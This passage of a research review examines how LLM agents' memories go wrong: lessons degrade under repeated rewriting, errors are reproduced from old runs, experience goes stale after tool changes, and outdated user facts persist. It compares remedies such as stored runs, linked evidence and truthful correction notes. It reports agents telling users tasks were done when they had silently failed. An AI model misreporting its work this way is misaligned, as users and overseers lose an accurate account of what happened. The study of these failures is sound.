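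ExpeL's rules could also lose detail through repeated editing. In a run on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, the top rule began with 28 votes. It covered examining an object by lamplight, and the instruction was to find both the object and the lamp, then try using the lamp before moving anything. After 200 rounds of editing, the rule had become "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which applies to any task. By then it had 99 votes, because each edit that replaced the text kept the vote count. Similarly, the AI Village summaries sometimes recorded that an agent had checked something but no longer recorded what it had checked.

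In another ALFWorld run, GPT-5-nano repeatedly revised lessons that GPT-5.4 had written. A third model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the lessons produced by 200 revisions, and 19 with no memory. More than half of the final lessons opened with advice to light everything with a desk lamp, although only eight of the tasks involved examining something under a lamp. Two of the final lessons were identical. GPT-5-nano is a weaker model than GPT-5.4, so its limits may explain some of the decline.

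Stronger models' scores also fell when they managed their own memories. On 50 test puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, reached 80% early in training and ended at 68% after 400 training puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Since each peak is the best of several measurements, chance probably exaggerates the declines from the peak. Comparing final scores with scores without memory is fairer, and two of the four models tested ended lower by that measure.

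Long-context degradation explains little of this. Zhang and colleagues added other puzzles to the prompt, making it up to eight times as long (roughly 790,000 tokens), and accuracy fell by less than four points.

### Keeping the runs instead

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of consolidation causes the damage by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do to its lessons. The table gives the model's accuracy after 400 training puzzles.

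| Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6% |
| Lessons it could rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons it could only add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons it could add or delete, but not edit | 64.0% |
| Lessons it could only add to, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Complete past solutions | 76.6% |

Rewriting the lessons makes them worse, and pruning them helps. Hiding the earlier lessons while the model wrote new ones helped even more, perhaps because old lessons mislead a model the way a failed draft does on its next attempt. But hiding them didn't help when the model updated its lessons only once every eight puzzles. It also led the model to write so many near-duplicates that they eventually overflowed the context. The model scored lower with even the best lessons than with complete solutions, so it must have lost some information when it first turned a solution into a lesson.

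The researchers also let the model choose between keeping a solution and writing a lesson from it. It mostly kept solutions. When they later removed the solutions and left only the lessons, accuracy fell back to about what it was without memory.

Stored runs also did well on more realistic tasks. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 51.6% of the time without memory and 91.1% with stored runs, compared with 57–75% for three methods that wrote lessons. With GPT-5-mini, two of those methods did slightly worse than no memory. However, each stored run in these tests was a summary, which the model never merged with others or revised. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping experiences separate rather than from keeping every detail.

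Lessons worked best for two of the four models tested on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks that agents carry out through the programming interfaces of apps. For one of those two models, though, the method had the correct answers when it wrote the lessons.

Another way to limit the damage is to prompt the model to rely less on its memory. A prompt found by automatic search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with faulty lessons from 47.9% to 66.3%. It included an instruction to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint" and to work from the puzzle's own examples first. Conversely, when Chen and colleagues told a model not to verify its memory, it adopted far more false claims.

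### How a deleted rule can come back

A bad lesson affects what the agent does, and the agent draws its later lessons from records of what it did. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this loop "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen once found an egg in a cabinet and wrote the rule "search the cabinets first". Its next task is to heat a potato, which is in plain view on the counter. The agent follows the rule and opens every cabinet before it picks up the potato and heats it. The record now contains a successful run that began with a cabinet search. After a few more runs like this, the agent reviews its successes, finds that they all began the same way and writes the rule again.

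If a developer deletes the original rule, these records remain, along with any new rules the model has written from them. The agent may stop searching cabinets for a while, but the model may recreate the rule the next time it draws lessons from the old records. Error reproduction can continue after the stored error is deleted, whereas error propagation requires that error to be retrieved.

Wang and colleagues split the chance of this happening into three parts. Let q be the chance that the model writes a new rule from records made under a bad one, α the chance that the new rule is then bad as well, and η the chance that the system stores it. The chance of all three is

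q × α × η

With q = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.9, for example, the formula gives 18%. Deleting the old rule leaves the records in place, so it doesn't directly lower q. A developer can lower q by setting those records aside, or lower η by checking new rules before storing them. The formula describes a single new rule and doesn't imply that errors will multiply.

The evidence that bad rules lead to more bad rules is only correlational. Wang and colleagues marked a rule as suspect if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often when they had retrieved it than when they hadn't. In most of the six settings, rules written from records made under a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect, by as much as 55 points. But a rule can look bad because agents retrieve it on difficult tasks, and other rules that come from those tasks would then look bad too. The data also don't include the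 number of rules in each group. Researchers could test the effect directly by planting a false rule, deleting it after some runs, and checking whether the model writes it again.

### Using a lesson once

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store past runs without the lessons the model draws from them. For each new task, their system retrieves similar runs and chooses whether to show them to the agent directly or have the model extract useful actions, an overall plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. When the task ends, the system stores the new run and its outcome and discards any guidance the model wrote.

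The system learns which option to choose from past results. Each attempt earns 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the model had to write guidance. For a new task, the system looks up N similar attempts and gives each option the score

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

where n is how many of those attempts used that option. The second term favours options the system has rarely tried.

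The researchers used ALFWorld to compare this system with others, including ExpeL and Reflexion. Reflexion is an earlier method in which the agent stores written reflections on its own attempts. The table gives success rates on tasks that none of the systems had trained on.

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| Reflexion | 46.7% | 87.3% | 98.0% |
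| ExpeL | 7.2% | 88.0% | 96.7% |
| Stored runs | 41.6% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Stored lessons | 42.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Stored runs and lessons | 33.3% | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| Stored runs, lessons discarded after use | 54.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% |

Reflexion raised Llama's success rate from 29% to 47%, while ExpeL cut it to 7%. Yet ExpeL raised the success rates of the other two models by 18 and 24 points. The value of written lessons depends on the model that writes and follows them, and a weak model can perform much worse with them than with no memory.

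The researchers ran the same comparison on the simulated shop WebShop and on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. Averaged over the three tests and three models, agents succeeded on about 41% of tasks without memory, 49% with stored lessons, 53.5% with stored runs and 59.9% when they discarded the lessons after use. But on ScienceWorld, Gemma did slightly better when it kept both runs and lessons than when it discarded the lessons.

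A closer comparison varied only whether the system discarded the guidance after the task or stored it for reuse. Llama succeeded on 54.7% of ALFWorld tasks when the system discarded it and on 26.7% when the system stored it. For Qwen the difference was only three points. These results show that storing the guidance was harmful, but they don't show that the agents were repeating past errors. Old guidance can also do harm when the agent retrieves it for a task it doesn't fit.

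Checking lessons before storing them had mixed effects. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons for Qwen on WebShop, Qwen's success rate with stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved lessons to the system that normally discards lessons, its success rate fell from 56% to 44%. The approved lessons were apparently better than none, but worse than advice written for the task at hand.

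This remedy can't remove errors from the runs themselves. A run shaped by bad guidance stays in the bank, and the model may later draw the same bad advice from it. Storing every run made two of Xiong and colleagues' agents worse. Here, however, each run is stored with its outcome, and most methods of writing guidance start from successful runs. This gives the system some of the benefit of selecting runs without deleting any, as long as it can tell which ones succeeded.

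### Lessons linked to the runs behind them

Lessons are short and easy to reuse, so a developer may not want to throw them away. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) let the agent check them instead.

One analysis covered tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with memory. A language model compared the failed runs with successful ones and linked 52% of 355 failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 of these cases. In others, the agent misread a valid lesson, applied it to the wrong kind of task or overlooked a better one. The remaining failures had no visible connection to memory, and some may have been chance, because an agent that has solved a task three times may still fail on the fourth attempt.

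In one of these failures, the agent followed an ExpeL rule that an ALFWorld lamp task was complete once the object lay beside the lit lamp. The run that had produced the rule contradicted it, but ExpeL had given the agent only the rule.

In Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, the model writes up to three lessons per run and never merges or edits them. Each lesson links to a summary of why its run succeeded or failed, and to the complete run. The researchers prompt the agent to open these links when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails.

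With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average score over eight sets of tasks was 79.5 without memory, 80–82 with three existing methods including ExpeL, and 90.2 with WikiTrace. An agent with the same lessons but no links scored 87.0, so most of the improvement came from the lessons. Separate lessons that were never rewritten worked well, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

The agent could use the links to settle disagreements between lessons. In PlanCraft, a test based on crafting items in Minecraft, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent with links opened the successful run, saw that the method worked and finished the task, while the agent without links followed the wrong lesson and failed. Links seemed to help most when the agent was stuck and looked for a specific fact in an old run. In those cases it scored 17 points higher than the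 agent with lessons alone.

Some of the 3.2-point advantage may come from the instruction to check lessons rather than from the evidence, because the agent without links didn't get that instruction. Even in runs where the agent with links never opened one, it did better than the agent without links and reported relying on fewer lessons, so the prompt may have made it more selective. A fairer comparison would tell both agents to question their lessons and give only one of them the old runs.

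### When memory gains more than it loses

An average score can hide tasks that memory has spoiled. Lee and colleagues therefore report two rates. Gain (G) is how often an agent with memory succeeds on tasks it usually fails without memory, and regression (R) is how often it fails tasks it usually solves. If the agent usually solves a share b of tasks without memory, memory gains more than it loses when

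(1 − b) × G > b × R

The more tasks an agent already solves, the fewer memory can fix and the more it can spoil. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks has four solved tasks for every failed one, so memory raises its success rate only if G, the share of failed tasks that memory fixes, is more than four times R, the share of solved tasks that it spoils. At 95%, G has to be more than 19 times R.

Chance contributes to both rates. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. This regression rate fell to 6.5% with lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace, so both kinds of memory made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already do. WikiTrace's gain exceeded the rerun's by 35 points, compared with 27 for lessons alone and 7–14 for the existing methods.

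Agents with stored experience did better overall than agents with no memory in most comparisons. The gains were most reliable when the agent had a record of which runs had succeeded and stored its experiences separately, and when the tasks left room for improvement. On PlanCraft tasks with unfamiliar target items, WikiTrace raised success from 56% to 81%. On customer-service tasks, which the agent already completed 87% of the time, lessons alone and all three existing methods scored slightly lower than no memory. WikiTrace scored 1.4 points higher than no memory, which is within the variation between trials.

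A good lesson can also help an agent more than a bad one hurts it. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen prepared advice for 30 AppWorld tasks. It solved 23% without advice, 40% with correct advice and 20% with advice of the same scope that contained a wrong rule, a gain of five tasks from the correct advice and a loss of one from the wrong advice. Llama's collapse with ExpeL shows that a bad lesson can do far more harm than that.

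WikiTrace's good results come from a fixed memory. Lee and colleagues built it once, from runs in which the agent had no memory, so no lesson could influence the runs that produced later ones. The agent also received every lesson at the start of each task, which would become impractical as the collection grew. A harder test would let WikiTrace keep adding lessons from runs that earlier lessons had influenced. The agent could then check a bad rule against the run it came from and find that the run seemed to support it.

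## Correct notes that have gone out of date

Checking a lesson against the run behind it doesn't help if the run was right and the world has since changed. In the Lisbon example, the agent saved the correct departure time, and the note became wrong only when the airline moved the flight. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with agents that learned to use a software tool, which then changed without warning.

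### A calendar field with a new name

In one example, an agent schedules a meeting and puts the participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar service requires. The service then renames the field "guests". When the user asks for another meeting, the agent receives an updated tool description listing "guests" but still writes "attendees". The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores an event with no participants. The agent tells the user the event is scheduled. An agent that has never used the calendar writes "guests" and succeeds.

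The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. The change could be a new field name, new labels for priority levels, or a new meaning for a number, so that priority 1 was the highest level in one version and the lowest in the other. Six models did the same final tasks under three conditions:

- no experience: the agent had never used the service
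- valid experience: the agent had done a similar task on the same version
- outdated experience: the agent had done a similar task on the other version

The agents did the earlier task themselves, and the researchers kept only the attempts with correct results. They ran every change in both directions so that any difference in difficulty between the versions would cancel out. Long-context degradation can't explain a gap between valid and outdated experience, because the histories were of similar length. Self-conditioning can't explain it either, because the earlier work had succeeded.

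The table gives the share of final tasks that the agents completed correctly.

| What changed | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field or value, given only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Field or value, also listed in the tool's description | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Meaning of a number, given in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Meaning of a number, missing from the documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |

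Incomplete documentation gave only the range of a number, such as 1 to 4, so newcomers had to guess what the numbers meant. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Experienced agents knew a meaning from the user's explanation in the earlier task. After the meaning changed, they all used the old one on their first attempt, which was reasonable because nothing they could read beforehand contradicted it. The 23% who succeeded corrected the result afterwards.

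Agents that failed despite complete documentation had less excuse, because they could have found the right answer with at most one search. When only the documentation gave the fields, newcomers searched it in every run, while experienced agents searched before their first attempt in at most 6% of runs. GLM-5.3-Flash once noticed that the tool's description no longer listed the old field but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience and complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

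Agents with valid experience skipped the documentation too, and for them this saved work and did no harm. Whether the habit pays off depends on how often tools change. With incomplete documentation, if a share *p* of an agent's experience is outdated, its success rate is

100% − 77% × *p*

This stays above the newcomers' 63% as long as *p* is below about 48%. With complete documentation, newcomers do almost as well as agents with valid experience, so even a small share of outdated experience can cancel the gain in success.

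### Services that accept a wrong request

The experiment depends on services that accept an outdated request without an error message, and real services often do. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent 219 altered requests to live services from 27 companies. When a request broke a rule that software could check, such as a list of allowed values, the service returned an error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in a written description, the service failed without reporting an error in 44 of 61 cases. One service for finding people returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", without indicating that it didn't recognize the second value.

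Twelve models then used such services for ordinary tasks. They noticed silent failures only 12% of the time and never repaired them. In 41% of cases, they told the user that something didn't exist when the service had misread the request. When the description gave only examples of the allowed values, the models chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts. After Li and colleagues put the full list in the tool's formal description, none of 89 attempts failed this way.

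These services hadn't changed, so the models' mistakes were wrong guesses rather than outdated habits. But the results suggest that an agent with an outdated habit often won't get an error message to correct it. A formal list also helps less once an agent has a habit. The description in Xu and colleagues' calendar example listed the new field, but agents with outdated experience still failed about half of the tasks like it.

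### Conversations, memory files and saved scripts

In those tests, the earlier task stayed in the conversation, and the agent could have done the final task without it. Xu and colleagues also designed tasks that required memory. For example, the user might say in the earlier request that two people are "my review panel" and later ask for a meeting with the review panel. An agent without the earlier task cannot know whom to invite.

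The researchers stored the experience in one of four forms: the conversation, a memory file the agent wrote for itself, the three notes from that file that best matched the new request, or a reusable script with a note.

| Where the experience was | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file | 7% | 99% | 72% |
| Retrieved notes | 10% | 96% | 76% |
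| Saved script and note | 3% | 91% | 61% |

Valid memory raised success from 3–10% to 91–100%. Even outdated memory was far better than none, because most of it was still true. In at least 95% of runs with outdated memory, the agents' first attempts included the right content, such as the names of the review panel. They failed because they put it in the wrong field or used the wrong value. Deleting an old memory because one detail has expired could therefore do more harm than keeping it.

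Written notes were less harmful than the earlier conversation. Agents working from notes searched the documentation in 24–34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents that could see the conversation. The notes were often outdated too, with 60–73% of the memory files recording the old field or value. Xu and colleagues didn't test why notes were safer, but a complete call in the history may be easier to copy than a note about it.

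More experience made agents less careful and less successful when a service had changed. They succeeded in 46% of final tasks after one earlier task in the conversation, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. The share that searched the documentation fell from 4% to zero. When the service hadn't changed, success stayed at 97–100% even with the longer history. This pattern would fit if models treat their past actions as examples, since ten examples of the old call would influence them more than one.

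### Checking before and after acting

Xu and colleagues tried several ways of helping agents with outdated experience. The table gives success rates, with a dash where they didn't run the test.

| What the researchers added | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| New version number and notice of an update | 50% | – |
| Documentation in the system prompt | 54% | – |
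| Documentation in the user's request | 99% | – |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | – |
| The same instruction in the user's request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% |
| Service returns the stored result after every change | 79% | – |

Telling agents about an update barely helped, even though the notice directed them to the documentation. An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation made things worse. Agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. They may have treated the instruction as already carried out, and they now had the old documentation in their history as well as the old call. The same instruction worked almost perfectly when it was in the user's request, provided the documentation contained the answer. When nothing had changed, however, it raised the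 average number of model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of text the model had to read by 40%.

Reading back the result helped whether the documentation was complete or incomplete, because the stored event shows what the service did with the request. Agents still made the old call first, then saw the mistake and repaired it. They needed 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about three for an agent with valid experience. The researchers tested the instruction to read back the result only with outdated experience, so these figures include the work of finding the right call, and a check that finds nothing wrong should take fewer model calls.

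Some models check the results of their calls without being told to. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every result, and with complete documentation and a typed tool description it always succeeded despite its outdated experience. In the same test, MiniMax-M3 never read back its results and succeeded 5% of the time. Across the six models, agents that made the old call recovered in 94 of 97 runs when they read back the result, but failed in 183 of 184 when they didn't.

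Agents don't always correct a mistake after seeing the result. When the service automatically returned the stored event, 77 runs still failed. In 59 of these, the agent received a result that showed the mistake but made no further attempt to fix it. A check after acting also comes too late for actions that the agent can't undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

### Why a history written by researchers can mislead

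Many studies of memory give agents a history that the researchers wrote. Xu and colleagues compared this with letting agents do the earlier task themselves. When the written history ended with the agent checking the stored event by reading it back, the success rate after a change was 88%, compared with 46% when agents had done the earlier task themselves. Agents given the written history had copied the check along with the outdated call. They read back their result in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for agents working from their own history.

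When the researchers removed the check from the written history, success fell to 58%. A study that used only the version with the check would have found that outdated experience lowered success by 11 points, compared with 54 for the agent's own experience. Even without the check, success was higher than the 46% after the agent's own work, so the check can't explain the whole difference.

These experiments used mostly small or fast models, artificial services and short tasks. Stronger models also do worse when tools change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) altered 123 tool servers to imitate real updates, and performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Xu and colleagues point out that the drop was smaller when the agents were given memory, planning or reflection. Memory doesn't always make a changed tool harder to use, and its effect probably depends on how much of it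 is still true.

### Choosing which notes to check

An agent with hundreds of notes can't check them all before it acts. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested which notes agents choose to check, using models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. An agent advising a business inherited six one-line memories. According to one, a targeted discount had driven customers away and must not be used again. A later record had withdrawn the ban, but nobody had updated the memory. Before responding to a competitor's price cut, the agent could look up the records behind two of the six memories.

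The agents looked up the ban in about one run in five, less often than by chance, and followed the outdated ban in 77% of runs. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show them the record behind the ban, 145 of 150 decisions agreed with the current record, up from 34 of 150.

Giving agents more lookups largely solved the problem. With four, they checked the ban 88.7% of the time. With only two, it helped to tell them to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action. In one set of memories, where the outdated ban concerned the most tempting option, this instruction raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory didn't materially change which ones agents checked. The instruction suits outdated bans, but it wouldn't draw an agent's attention to an old field name or departure time.

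### Old and new facts side by side

Agents can also follow an outdated fact when the correction is in their context. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that a later statement replaces an earlier one. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, two Qwen models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%. The length hardly changed, so long-context degradation can't be the cause.

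Many of these outdated facts were true in the real world, while the corrections were invented. In one case, the early statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and the later one named Thomas Kyd. Models that chose Beaumarchais may have been relying on their training rather than on the older statement.

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four small Qwen3 models on everyday choices, such as which meeting room to book. The prompt contained the current room from a calendar and a saved note naming a different one. The smallest model followed the note 19% of the time, and the others almost never did. But when the researchers made the note look newer than the calendar entry, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, followed it in 94–100% of cases. Trusting the newer of two dates is usually sensible, so a wrong date on a note can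 be as harmful as a wrong fact. Agents that rewrite their notes could have this problem if each rewrite gives an old fact a new date.

Agents that use tools also overlook current information in their memory. In the harder tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent retrieved notes containing the correct latest value in 55 runs but acted on that value in only 30 of them.

### Memories that a later remark cancels

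People don't usually announce that something they said months ago is no longer true. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark cancels an earlier one without mentioning it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The researchers then tested a model with three kinds of question:

- a direct one, such as whether the user still cycles to work
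- one that assumes the old fact, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- an open one, such as a request for this week's commuting plan

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 55.2% overall. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it correctly answered 92% of direct questions, 71% of open ones, and only 30% of those that assumed the old fact was still true. When it had to work out a consequence, as with the broken leg, it scored 69%, 55% and 14%. A model can therefore identify a memory as outdated when asked directly, but still treat it as current when the user's question does.

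Some of the test's expected conclusions are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling. A careful assistant might ask before changing its memory.

Longer use leaves more old facts to trip over. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated conversations lasting from a week to three months, in which users changed their preferences, plans and budgets. Their score rewards an answer for including current facts and penalizes it for using expired ones:

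score = share of required facts included − *w* × share of expired facts used

Here *w* is the share of the marking criteria that concern expired facts, and the score can't go below zero. If an answer should contain three current facts and avoid one expired fact, *w* is 1/4. An answer that includes all four facts scores 0.75, whereas an ordinary memory test would give it full marks.

Six memory systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, lost about 12% of their points to this penalty after a week of conversations and 29% after three months. The researchers also examined 25 wrong recommendations by the best system and traced 16 to outdated memories. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent still recommended a historical biography. Memory systems nevertheless recalled facts much better than models given as much of the conversation as fit in their context.

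Notes about physical surroundings can also go out of date. In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a simulated household robot might see a book on a bed, later see it on a desk, and then have to fetch it. The researchers sampled 400 failures from across the benchmark, and 61.3% of them began when the model acted on a memory that its own history contradicted.

One remedy is to resolve conflicts when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question that depends on it. Chao and colleagues built a system that compares each new remark with older memories, including indirectly related ones, and marks those that no longer hold. The system raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%. It scored about 90% on direct questions, but only 32% and 43% on open questions about the two kinds of conflict.

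In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) check the answer instead. Their system drafts a reply, lists what has changed in the user's life, and checks whether the draft still depends on the old situation. This is necessary because a commuting plan can depend on the user cycling without mentioning it. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the check raised the score on the same 400 scenarios from 39.5% to 73.6% and took about six extra model calls per question. It also rewrote 80% of replies in a separate test where nothing had changed, mostly by adding an unnecessary question for the user. A version that could repair drafts but not add questions rewrote 3% of those replies and scored 72.3% on the 400 scenarios.

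## Correcting, deleting or keeping the record of a mistake

Whenever a harness shortens an agent's history, retries a failed step or hands a half-finished task to another model, its developer has to decide what happens to the record of earlier mistakes. Cleaning up the history changes the text but not the world it describes, so it can make the history wrong, just as an outdated note becomes wrong because the world has changed.

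Suppose the booking agent has just bought the ticket to Lisbon for 13 May, and someone notices that the user needed to fly on the 14th. The developer has five options.

| Option | History afterwards | World afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the mistake | No purchase | Ticket for the 13th |
| Rewrite it as a success | Purchase for the 14th | Ticket for the 13th |
| Add a correction | Purchase for the 13th, and a note that the date should be the 14th | Ticket for the 13th |
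| Restore history and world together | No purchase | No ticket |
| Leave the failure visible | Purchase for the 13th | Ticket for the 13th |

### Reasons for each choice

The case for deletion rests on self-conditioning and contextual drag, because a model can't imitate a mistake that it can't read. Anthropic's *best practices* for its programming agent, Claude Code, recommend a form of deletion. If the agent is still wrong after two corrections on the same problem, the user should clear the session and start again with a better prompt. Anthropic says a clean session "almost always" beats a long one full of corrections, but gives no measurements. Unlike plain deletion, this approach keeps the lesson, which the user puts into the new prompt, and the changed files, which the new session can still read.

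Rewriting a mistake as a success does more than deleting it, because it replaces a bad example with a good one and shows the model the right answer. Correct histories produced better answers in the running-sum experiment, but a wrong total there existed only in the text, so editing the text was enough to fix it.

Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, recommends leaving failures in the agent's context because "erasing failure removes evidence". Ji helped build Manus, a general-purpose agent that makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task. Ji argues that a model should be less likely to repeat a failed command if the command and its error message remain in context, but gives no measurements.

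Cost is another reason to leave a history alone. Providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, as long as everything before it is unchanged. In 2025, Claude Sonnet cost $0.30 per million tokens for reused text and $3 for new text, so editing an early line made everything after it ten times as expensive to process. Ji is also aware that agents copy their own earlier actions. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions, so the developers varied the wording and format of its record.

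The few measurements conflict on whether keeping the record of a mistake makes an agent more likely to repeat it. Pakhomov and colleagues describe experiments by Esmail Gumaan with very small models (up to 1.7 billion parameters). Recording a failed call together with its error made the model more likely to choose that call next. But in complete runs, deleting the failure and retrying from a clean context led to the most repeats of the failed call and didn't raise the success rate.

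A correction keeps the evidence of the mistake and adds what the agent should have done. Pakhomov and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which agents corrected an error 78.7% of the time with a correct hint, 46.3% with an empty hint and 35.6% with no hint. However, someone has to know the right answer to write the correction.

Restoring both the agent's history and its environment to their state before the mistake is the only option that removes the mistake itself. It works only for actions the developer can undo.

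### One wrong value and four histories

These arguments are hard to settle in ordinary runs, where an edit to the history usually changes several things at once. If a developer rewrites a failed step as a success, the agent both sees the right value and reads that the work is done. Pakhomov and colleagues separated the history from the environment by pausing agents mid-task and saving the complete state of both. They could then return to the same moment repeatedly and change only the history or only the environment before another model continued the task.

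Their first set of tasks came from AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. It queries tools to find the right item for each empty slot and then enters it. The researchers took 319 runs that were two-thirds finished and had a wrong item entered by the agent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued each run from four versions of the history, for up to 24 more steps. The wrong item stayed in the grid every time.

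In one run, the agent had put item C1795 in a slot that should have held C4801. The rewritten history showed the agent entering C4801 and the tool accepting it. The truthful note left the original call in place and added a user message saying that C1795 was wrong and still in the grid, and that the right item was C4801. The neutral note was a message of the same length with no information, padded with the letter "a", to test whether an extra message alone could make a difference.

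Recovery is the share of the next three unfinished or wrong slots that held the right item at the end.

| History | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| With a neutral note | 50.6% |
| With a truthful note | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as correct | 43.7% |

The truthful note raised recovery by about 15 points over the neutral one, and rewriting the history lowered recovery by about 6 points compared with leaving it unedited. Both effects appeared in both models. If agents just copied whatever value they could see, the rewritten history should have led to higher recovery than the unedited one, because it contained the right item in place of the wrong one.

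Of the loss, 2.3 points came from the falsified slot and 4.1 came from other slots, which the edit hadn't touched. The agent may use its history to track the remaining work and so not return to a slot marked as finished, which would explain the loss from the falsified slot. Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism for the larger loss from the other slots.

The gain from the note was more local, with 11.6 of its 15 points coming from the slot it named. In the 47 runs where the wrong slot didn't count towards recovery, the note helped GPT-5.5 but made Claude Sonnet 5 worse.

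Most of the note's benefit came from giving the agent the right item. In a separate set of runs, the full note raised recovery by 16.5 points over the unedited history, and a note containing only the right item raised it by 11.7. A note that identified the mistake without giving the right item had no measurable effect. The 66% therefore measures how well agents use a correction that includes the answer. A harness often won't have the answer, and if it does, it may be able to fix the grid directly.

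The researchers tested the rewritten history on the same 319 runs, both with the wrong item still in the grid and with the right item put in its place. Rewriting lowered recovery by 5.5 points when the wrong item remained, and by 1.6 points, which could be chance, when the grid was also corrected. Most of the harm came from the history making a false claim about the grid, but rewriting brought no clear gain even when the two matched.

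This doesn't contradict the evidence for self-conditioning. The history in one of these runs had 391 messages, and the edit changed only one call and its receipt. Removing one mistake from a history that long hardly changes its share of errors, so the edit could remove little self-conditioning. Cleaning a history full of failures might help more.

The comparison also doesn't separate the truth of a message from its form. The helpful message was a true note from the user, while the harmful one was false and appeared as the agent's own action. Chen and colleagues found that some models reject an error far more readily when it seems to come from someone else, and that alone could favour the note. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to add a false note from the user and a true edit to the agent's own action.

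The step limit is less of a worry because the gap between the two edits' effects was already 26 points after six steps, when nearly all the runs were still going, and had narrowed to 22 points by the end. More time might still have removed some of the difference, since about 80% of runs with the rewritten history used all 24 steps, compared with 60% of those with the truthful note.

Mistakes like these are common in the benchmark. The 319 runs came from a larger collection in which agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of those tasks, the grid still held a wrong item that a tool had confirmed as entered.

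### A receipt for something that didn't happen

In their second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues also varied the state of the app data. They let GPT-5.5 work on each of 65 everyday app tasks from AppWorld until it first changed some data, for instance by saving a draft email. They saved the database from just before and just after the change, and prepared two receipts, the app's own confirmation and an error message saying that the operation had not taken effect.

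Pairing each of the two databases with each of the two receipts gives four situations, two of which have a false receipt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued every task twice from each situation. The table shows the share of runs in which the model completed the whole task.

| Receipt | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
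| Failure | 45% | 38% |

When the change was missing, a success receipt cost the agents about 17 points. When it was present, the same receipt gained them about 10. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

10 − (−17) = 27 points

If a success receipt had affected the agent equally in both worlds, the interaction would have been zero. A large positive value means the receipt's effect depended on whether it accurately described the database.

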